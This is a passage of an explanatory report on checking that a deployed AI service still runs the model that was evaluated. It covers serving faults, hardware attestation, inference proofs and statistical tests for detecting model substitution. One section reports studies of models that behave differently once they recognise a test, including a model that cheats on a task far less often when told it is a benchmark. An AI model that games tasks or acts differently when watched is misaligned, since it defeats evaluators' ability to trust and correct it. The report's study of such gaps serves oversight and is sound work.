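Software faults probably affect more answers than hardware faults do. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how three separate faults made Claude models worse during August and early September. Anthropic was running Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs.

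On 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a tester using Google's service would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

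Anthropic has since decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the live system to catch errors like this one. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error. Even a test through the public service could easily have missed it in the first weeks, when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, because only about ten of 1,200 questions would have reached the wrong servers. Comparing files wouldn't have helped either, because every server probably had the files intended for it. An auditor would have needed to know which group of servers produced each response and which group should have.

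The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever have appeared, so an answer to an English question might include a Thai word. Some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic was affected.

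The evaluations missed this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so one stray word need not spoil the final answer to a test question. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Digests of the weights would have matched throughout. A digest of the server settings would have changed on 25 August, but Anthropic had made that change itself, so the mismatch would have looked like an ordinary update.

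The third fault was in the step that picks each token from a list of the most probable candidates. Claude calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the TPU, had moved some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different parts of the calculation could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

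In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed a new version of this code and removed the workaround, because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong tokens. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar symptoms. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, though it never reproduced the bug there. Anthropic again doesn't say what share of traffic was affected.

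This fault was hard to test for because it was intermittent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run just before and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. A digest of the serving software would have shown that the code changed in late August, but not that the new code was wrong or that the compiler's bug predated the change.

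A daily comparison might still have shortened the investigation. Anthropic writes that it had no clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes, and that when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it didn't immediately think of the change it had made that day to how requests were distributed. A dated list of every difference between the live system and the reference record, including the routing rules, would have shown that change on the day complaints rose. Such a delay can affect many answers. If 0.8% of Heron 2's 10 million daily requests had gone to the wrong servers from 5 to 29 August, those servers would have produced about 1.9 million answers.

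### How attestation works

The checks so far depend on the operator's own tools, and an outsider has to believe what the operator reports. Attestation replaces part of that trust with a statement signed by the hardware about which software and data it loaded. On a server with this feature, the process goes as follows:

1. At start-up, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the operator's other software can't read or change. Before any program runs there, the processor computes a digest of what the area contains, including the operating system and its start-up instructions. This digest is called the measurement.
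2. A program in the protected area creates a key for encrypted connections and gives the processor a digest of the public half.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the digest of the key, the version of its own firmware and whether anyone has turned on debugging. The signing key comes from a secret built into the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's published certificates. If the firmware is out of date or debugging is on, the outsider rejects the report.
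5. The outsider compares the measurement with the one in the reference record.
6. The outsider connects with the key named in the report. The connection then leads to the machine that produced the report and not to another one behind the same address.

Northgate can make the comparison with the record only if it noted the measurement during the evaluation, or if the operator publishes enough for Northgate to rebuild the same software and compute the measurement itself. Heron 2 also runs mostly on GPUs, which need their own signed report.

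The server reads the weights from disk only after the processor has taken the measurement, so the measurement doesn't cover them directly. Tinfoil's Modelwrap addresses this by putting the root of the weights' Merkle tree in the start-up instructions, but the measurement must also cover dm-verity, the tool that checks the weights against that root. Without that check, the server could load any model and still produce a valid report.

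Even then, the check usually leaves out much of the served configuration, partly because many services run their filters or retrieval on separate machines. The table covers each item in Heron 2's record.

| Item in the record | Does attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, prompt template | Yes, if the measured software checks them against a measured digest |
| Serving software | Yes, if it is part of what the processor measures or checks |
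| System prompt | Only if it is part of the measured software; often a separate application adds it |
| Output filter | Only if it runs on an attested machine |
| Guideline collection | Usually not, because it sits in a separate database |
| Sampling settings | Usually not, because they arrive with each request |
| Routing | No, because it happens before the request reaches the machine |
| Hardware | The report shows that the chip is genuine, but not that it calculates correctly |

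This method would have missed Anthropic's compiler bug. The servers were running exactly the software that Anthropic had installed, so their reports would have been valid every day. The method might have caught the routing error, but only if the long-context servers had a different measurement and the customer's software checked it on every connection. Each check covers only one server, and Heron 2 has 200. The outsider also has to trust the chip maker and the data centre's physical security, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false reports.

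Attestation is still the best way to show an outsider which model files a remote server has loaded. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it needs the provider's cooperation, and they see it as a complement to tests of the model's answers, which don't need that cooperation.

### Proving where an answer came from

A cryptographic proof of inference works without special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a digest. With each answer, it can then send a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer when applied to the user's prompt. The user's software checks the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

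Such proofs turn the model's calculation into a long list of equations and test random combinations of them. Without the randomness, a cheating provider could get past the matrix checksum by changing the row (43 50) to (44 49), which still adds up to 93. If the checker instead multiplies the two columns by random numbers, say 3 and 7, before adding, the correct row gives 479 and the altered one 475. The provider can't prepare for this without knowing the multipliers in advance. A miscalculating chip would fail the same test, so a proof can catch hardware faults that attestation can't.

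The obstacle is the amount of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Faster systems have appeared since, so 15 minutes is best read as an upper limit for a model of that size. Heron 2 has 70 billion parameters, but even at 15 minutes per answer, proving all 10 million daily answers would keep about 104,000 GPUs busy around the clock, compared with the 400 that produce the answers.

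Spot checks are more realistic. The provider would commit to all its answers at the end of the day, and an auditor would then pick 100 at random and ask for proofs. The proofs would take 25 GPU-hours. If 5% of the answers had come from a different model, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one of the 200 servers had run a different model, the chance would be 39%.

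Proof systems also work with whole numbers instead of the usual floating-point format, so the provider has to convert the model. Northgate would then have to evaluate the converted version, as it would any quantised one, and the service would have to use that version for its answers. For now, proofs are practical for small models and for occasional checks on large ones, but not for every answer a busy service gives.

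### When an unchanged model behaves differently

Even if every check succeeds and Heron 2 is exactly the system that Northgate tested, it may treat real users differently from testers, because a model can often recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. They compared the decisions agents made in safety tests when they ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle with similar decisions in real use.

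All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. This is perhaps surprising, since the usual worry is that a model behaves well only when watched. Hsu and Arnesen link the gap to what the models believed the test was for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its success rate. Telling it the true purpose or a false one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

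The gap can also be in the opposite direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls these results very tentative. They fit reasonably well with OpenAI's, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

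The gap differs in direction and size between models, so an auditor can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. OpenAI has started to track it directly. Northgate could similarly grade a sample of Heron 2's real conversations, with the users' permission, by the same rules as its 300 dangerous requests, and add both results to the record. If the two results differ when the model is known to be unchanged, an auditor who later finds the same difference will have no reason to think somebody has replaced the model.

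## Detecting a change from the model's answers alone

A customer who uses a hosted model has no files to hash and usually no attestation to verify, but can still send requests and study the answers if the provider's terms permit testing. A behavioural test statistically compares a model's answers at two times or from two services. It can reveal a change that no file digest covers, such as a new system prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the system changed, and its result is always probabilistic.

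### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token it computes a score z for every candidate, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature. The service then draws one candidate at random. If only two candidates are plausible and their scores are 2 and 1, it draws the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

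A temperature of zero should therefore give identical answers, but it often doesn't, because the scores vary slightly with the order in which the software adds and rounds numbers. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the answers vary mainly because the changing load on the service changes how many requests the software processes together.

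Two requests sent a second apart may also reach different types of GPU. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that the choice of serving program can change a model's output even when the weights and settings stay the same.

Most of these differences are too small to matter, but they can swap two nearly tied candidates. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several hosts of two open models, with random sampling turned off, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly. An alarm based on exact comparison would therefore go off constantly, much like one based on OpenAI's system_fingerprint codes.

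### How many answers a comparison needs

A hypothesis test allows for this variation. The auditor assumes that nothing has changed and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, the auditor raises an alarm. At a significance level of 5%, an unchanged service will trigger a false alarm in 5% of tests. The test can also miss a real change, and its power is the probability of detecting one.

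Suppose Heron 2, the imaginary medical assistant, advised seeing a doctor in 50% of its answers to a set of borderline questions, and the auditor wants to notice if the rate rises to 55%. The number of answers needed in each sample is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. This comes to about 1,560 answers before and 1,560 after. A rise to 60% would take only about 385 in each sample, but a rise to 51% would take about 39,000, because the number grows with the square of the precision required.

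Tracking rare errors also takes many questions. Heron 2 got 4% of its medical questions wrong in the evaluation. Detecting a rise to 5% with fresh questions each time would take about 6,700 questions per sample, more than five times as many as Northgate, its evaluator, asked. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore bad at detecting small changes, so most of the methods below use some feature of the answers that changes more when the model does.

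Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate raises between three and four a year for each endpoint (one model as offered by one provider), or about two a day across 200 endpoints. The auditor can repeat a failed test and act only if the second one fails too. If the two tests are independent, this cuts false alarms to about one in 27 years per endpoint, but a test with 80% power then catches only 64% of changes.

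### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer can check whether a service has changed by comparing its answers today with saved ones. This needs no copy of the model, so it works for closed models too. The saved answers should come from the time of the evaluation, because comparing with last week's answers can't reveal a change made between the evaluation and last week.

Some services return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the likeliest candidates, usually the top 5 to 20, and they carry much more information than the one token the service happened to draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

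1. The monitoring program repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. For each candidate token, it averages the log probabilities from the earlier period and those from the later one. If a response leaves out a candidate, the program uses the lowest value in that response.
3. It takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and averages these differences to get a single number, S.
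4. It mixes all the responses together, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates S. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which S was at least as large as the original.

Suppose three candidates have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.09 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, so S is 0.12. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.12, the p-value is 0.003. The shuffles reflect the service's usual fluctuations, so auditors don't need to know the size of those fluctuations in advance.

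To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting some of them. The changes range from barely noticeable to drastic. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared the method with two others. One, Model Equality Testing, compares whole answers character by character, and the other uses 100 multiple-choice questions about algebra.

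| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. Model Equality Testing did as well only when half the weights were removed. All the methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

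The costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten responses from each version, so an hourly monitor needs about ten hours after a change to collect that many from the new version. TinyChange contains no quantised models, although quantisation alters nearly every weight and the method should be able to detect much of it.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a model had really changed, so they set a strict threshold that required S to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on the 19 endpoints they monitored on OpenAI's own service. Thirty-four of the changes involved open models, which customers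 might expect to be stable because the weights are public.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of these, said it makes changes regularly. At least one change looks harmless, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed. The strict threshold was sensible because, at a rate of 0.86 changes a year, a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about four false alarms for every real change.

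The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned. It also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it checks only the first token, so it would miss a setting that makes long answers end sooner.

#### Using near-ties when only text is available

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. B3IT looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's top two candidates for the first token are practically tied. At a temperature of zero, rounding differences determine which candidate is chosen, so the service gives one answer on some requests and the other on the rest. Even a tiny change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which the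 service gives the same answer every time.

The formula for P(i) shows why low temperatures help. Suppose a change to the model raises the score of one of two tied candidates by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that candidate's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the difference would take about 628,000 answers in each sample. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%, and 66 answers in each sample are enough. If the candidates are not tied before the change, a low temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model picks the same token before and after.

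To find border inputs, the program sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts. Each later check collects only three answers per prompt. Three answers would be too few with a single prompt, because an unchanged model that is exactly tied between two answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

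On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, at its best settings, had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight changed, counting only cases where at least four days of one pattern were followed by at least four days of another. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is better evidence than anything in the earlier survey because the test detected a documented replacement. However, under the four-day rule, a customer would have learned of the change several days late.

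Border inputs were found for 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints searched, depending on the search effort. The method doesn't work if the start of a reasoning model's output is hidden. Border inputs also differ between models, so if the model really is replaced, the customer has to search for new ones.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Comparing a service's answers over time can't reveal that it was running the wrong model from the start. To detect that, the auditor needs a trusted copy to compare against. If the model is open or the developer has shared its files, the auditor can run the evaluated weights on a separate machine. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the study that introduced Model Equality Testing found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the Llama endpoints it audited.

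#### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use ordinary conversations as prompts and send each one to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times. The trusted copy scores each of the 101 answers based on how far down its own list of candidates each token ranked. The auditor then records where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's 100, on a scale from 0 to 1.

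If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should therefore spread out evenly. The test measures the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even. A quantised model might produce too many answers that the original considers unusual, which pushes the ranks towards one end and makes ω² larger.

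Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. The significance level was 5%, so a test that couldn't detect the altered model would have an average power of about 0.05.

| Change | Average power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation (three models) | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 8-bit quantisation (three models) | 0.05 to 0.13 |
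| Hidden prompt that removes safety limits | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The test detected hidden prompts well, 4-bit quantisation fairly well and 8-bit quantisation hardly at all. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. On real hosts, it flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models themselves on another type of GPU, it flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials.

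An audit takes only 100 short answers from the service, but 10,000 from the local copy. Generating the local answers is easy with the small models in the study, which had at most 11 billion parameters, but considerably more work with a model the size of Heron 2.

#### API-TAIL and the settings that hosts don't publish

The ranks are evenly spread only if the host uses the same settings as the auditor, and hosts seldom publish theirs. A host may apply a repetition penalty or add a short system prompt while still serving the right weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates such differences and is meant to catch a host that sends only some of its requests to another model.

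The test runs each returned answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising the text is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with 1%. The score of an answer is

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model itself would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A typical answer scores close to 0. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one genuine answer in 740 would score above 3.

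Unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a second model adds a few answers with very high scores. API-TAIL first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out around zero, which removes most of the common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and counts the high scores from each. In the study, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

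Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with 143,955 responses. On 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure statistical power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the genuine model, in 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length.

| Share of answers from another model | Median power with 200 requests | Range |
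|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.07 to 1.00 |

The zeros all come from long answers by one substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model as served by its developer. Even 400 requests didn't help. With short answers, the test detected that release 42% of the time at a 10% share. This gap matters because an outdated version of the right model is among the most likely faults in a real deployment.

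API-TAIL is also unsuitable for finding quantised models. The permitted settings included quantised weights, and three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights passed almost every time. It cannot detect faults that affect a very small share of requests, such as the 0.8% affected in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. One audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes between two and eight minutes on a GPU, so it is at least practical to repeat.

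#### When the auditor has no weights

For a closed model, the trusted copy has to be another service, normally the developer's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares a reseller's answers with those of such a service. The test asks simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as choosing a number or a colour at random. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours different answers, so 50 answers to each of five questions form a recognisable pattern. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test detected most cases in which one model had completely replaced another, for between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

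IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), also relies on random choices. It starts with a small pilot sample to estimate how many requests the full audit will need. That number depends heavily on how similar the two models are, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand.

Both approaches assume that the developer's service is the right standard. If the developer changes the model, the reseller's answers will still match the developer's. To detect such a change, the auditor has to compare the developer's current answers with those saved at the evaluation.

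### When a permitted change looks like a different model

Mei and colleagues found that leaving repetition penalties out of the permitted settings would have raised the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service to 27%. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* that the problem is much worse for coding agents, where the provider controls the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before it answers.

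One study set up an honest service that always ran Qwen3.5-27B, but in nine different configurations taken from the model's documentation or common practice, and audited it with six published methods at a significance level of 5%. Every method gave a false positive in at least one configuration. When reasoning was off, Model Equality Testing, the rank-based uniformity test and IRIS rejected the service in every audit.

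When Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements with the default configuration alone, collecting more data raised the false alarm rate on open models from 24% with one batch of coding tasks to 37% with four. A hypothesis test checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Turning off reasoning changes the distribution, so a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect a difference, even though the model itself has not changed.

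Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because some permitted changes have a larger effect than changing the weights does. On Lu and colleagues' scale, three permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the model, including a 4-bit one, were only 1.7 to 3.1 units from it. With a threshold high enough to accept every permitted configuration, the test detected none of the three altered versions and only 26% of substitutes overall.

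CertClaim instead makes the list of permitted configurations part of the provider's claim. Lu and colleagues call this list a deployment contract. The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration and keeps separate reference measurements for each. During an audit, the auditor calculates a p-value for every configuration and rejects the claim only if every p-value is at or below the significance level. For example, if three configurations have p-values of 0.001, 0.20 and 0.003, the provider passes because the answers are consistent enough with the second configuration.

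A single permitted configuration also has to fit all the evidence. Suppose the agent's way of working fits only the configuration with reasoning, while its word choice fits only the one without. A test that checked each kind of evidence separately would pass the service, but CertClaim rejects it because no permitted configuration fits both.

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight claimed models in 18 settings, using 44 models and about 37,000 coding sessions. It kept false alarms within the statistical limit in every setting and had an average AUC of 0.992, while no earlier method exceeded 0.77. CertClaim was weakest on models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a close relative, where its AUC fell to 0.877. Before testing a model, the auditor needs 4 to 16 batches of reference tasks for each of six to nine configurations.

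A contract written for billing disputes may allow too many configurations for a safety audit. A customer who has paid for Qwen3.5-27B gets it whether or not reasoning is on, but an evaluator who tested the model only with reasoning has no results for the other mode. For Heron 2, the contract should list only configurations that Northgate has evaluated. An answer pattern that fits none of them would then mean users are getting something untested, even if the weights are correct.

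### How far tests of answers can be trusted

Cai and colleagues tried most of the methods available in early 2025 and concluded that text alone is unreliable evidence of a subtle or deliberate substitution. They trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Asking a model about itself usually revealed its family, but revealed its size or precision less than 5% of the time.

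Benchmarks did little better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% in an 8-bit format. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a change in temperature could also explain a slightly lower score. Model Equality Testing detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it raised an alarm no more often than by chance. A provider acting in bad faith can also tune its service for known probes, so passing a published set of questions is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

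Cai and colleagues regarded log probabilities as the strongest evidence available without the provider's help. But four of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025 didn't return any, and the values differed slightly even between two of the researchers' own machines running the same model. They therefore recommended attestation.

Later work has answered some of these objections. Log probability tracking compares a service with its own past, so it doesn't need a local copy that behaves identically, and B3IT works without log probabilities on most endpoints. The rank-based uniformity test draws its prompts from ordinary conversations, which makes it harder to tune for. API-TAIL can usually detect a different model when it gives 10% of the answers. Model Equality Testing had failed at 20%, though against a different kind of substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted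 LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) accepts that tests of answers have limited robustness and instead examines the summaries some services give of a model's reasoning.

The objection about quantisation has held up better. The rank-based uniformity test can't reliably detect 8-bit versions, and API-TAIL allows quantised weights by design. CertClaim detects 4-bit and 6-bit versions but treats official 8-bit ones as permitted. The two tests over time might detect the day a provider switched to a quantised model, but not that it had used one all along. Most of the evidence about deliberate substitution comes from simulations by the tests' designers, so it probably overstates how well the tests would work against a provider who had studied them.

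These tests are therefore better at catching accidents and unannounced updates than at proving that a provider is honest. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but a pass doesn't rule out a change that was too small, too rare or of the wrong kind for that test to detect. The table lists the methods by the access they need. Some of the costs cover a year of monitoring and others a single audit.

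| Method | Access needed | Smallest change detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token, plus earlier responses | One step of fine-tuning, or removal of 0.1% of the weights | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Token-efficient change detection (B3IT) | Text at a temperature of zero, plus earlier answers | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
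| Miao and colleagues' test | Text, plus a trusted service with the same model | Complete replacement by another model | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus the model's weights | 4-bit quantisation; not 8-bit | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit |
| API-TAIL | Text, plus the model's weights | Another model behind 10% of answers, in most cases | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes per audit |
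| CertClaim | Coding sessions, a list of permitted configurations, and the weights or a trusted service | 4-bit and 6-bit quantisation | Six coding sessions and extra probes per audit, after 4 to 16 batches per configuration |

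## Who should hold the record and run the comparison

The owner of a backup usually trusts whoever runs the check, because both want the data intact. An AI provider has more mixed interests. It often holds the model, the reference record and the monitoring logs, but reporting a mismatch could mean paying for a new evaluation or losing a customer. Outsiders can get some evidence by testing the model's answers, but a pass can't rule out a change, so a regulator or customer still has to rely on the record and whoever keeps it.

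The record can become unreliable even when everyone is honest. Suppose the engineers who run Heron 2 get tired of alarms after routine updates, so they have the deployment script write new digests into the record with each update. Every later comparison will pass, even if the script has installed the wrong version. Baker and colleagues warn that, similarly, one mistake in storage can damage every copy under the same administrators, and their correlation factor allows for this. Such mistakes seem to be common. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, cites a report that operator error caused three-quarters of the data-loss incidents at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years.

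### How libraries check one another's copies

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a program at Stanford Libraries that helps libraries preserve electronic journals and books. LOCKSS says its global network has 80 libraries. Each library keeps its own copy of the material, and LOCKSS keeps no master list of checksums. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* describes such a list as a central point of failure or attack, since anyone who could change it could make altered copies look correct.

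Instead, the libraries' computers compare their copies in polls. CLOCKSS, an archive that publishers and libraries run with the same software, describes a poll as follows:

1. One computer picks a random sample of the others that hold the same material and sends each of them a fresh random number.
2. Each of these voters adds a random number of its own, computes a digest of the two numbers together with each file, and sends back the results.
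3. The first computer makes the same calculation from its own files and compares the digests.
4. If its copy of a file disagrees with the consensus, it fetches a new copy from a voter in the majority and checks that too.

The random numbers force each voter to read its files again instead of sending old digests. In about 2014, when CLOCKSS had 12 computers, each called a poll on a given item roughly every 100 days, so the network checked one of the 12 copies about every eight days.

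*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a design in which a computer repairs its copy only after losing a vote by a landslide, while a split vote raises an alarm for a person to investigate. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* gives disagreement with 80% of the votes as an example of a landslide. The design is deliberately cautious because a system that repairs quickly and automatically can also spread a bad copy quickly.

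Suppose a library polls 10 of 60 others, and 20 of the 60 are conspiring to alter an article. With a threshold of 80%, the altered version wins only if at least eight of the ten voters are conspirators, which happens in about one poll in 700. If the conspirators always voted for their version, about 72% of polls would be too evenly split to settle and would raise an alarm. Maniatis and colleagues also simulated attacks lasting decades. Even when an attacker took control of a third of the computers at once, continuing the attack raised the chance of a reader seeing a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%.

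### Why secret weights need another arrangement

Every voter in a poll needs a full copy of the material. That works for libraries because they already subscribe to the journals. Polling also doesn't make theft easier, because a library can get a repair only for material it has previously proved it held. With a closed model, the developer normally lets few others hold the weights, and each extra copy would give thieves another target.

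Majority voting is also an unreliable way to decide which version of a model is right, because operators change AI services on purpose, whereas LOCKSS is designed to prevent change. If Heron 2's operator installed an untested version on all 200 servers, that version would win every vote.

Two parts of the design can still be useful. The core of the reference record is only a few kilobytes, so Northgate can give signed copies to a regulator and several customers. If the operator later presents an altered record, it won't match theirs. Having several holders also reduces dependence on a single private key. Maniatis and colleagues avoided such long-term secrets because secrets tend to leak over decades. An evaluation usually matters for a much shorter time, but a stolen key would still let someone sign a false record.

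An auditor can also use LOCKSS's random numbers without keeping the weights. While Northgate has the files for the evaluation, it can generate 365 random numbers and compute the digest of each number followed by the weights. At 2 GB per second this takes about seven hours, and the results fill about 23 kilobytes. Northgate can then send the operator one number a day for a year and compare each reply with the stored digest. It must keep the unused numbers secret for this to work. But a correct reply proves only that the operator still has the evaluated files somewhere, so the servers could be running a different model.

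### What outsiders can confirm today

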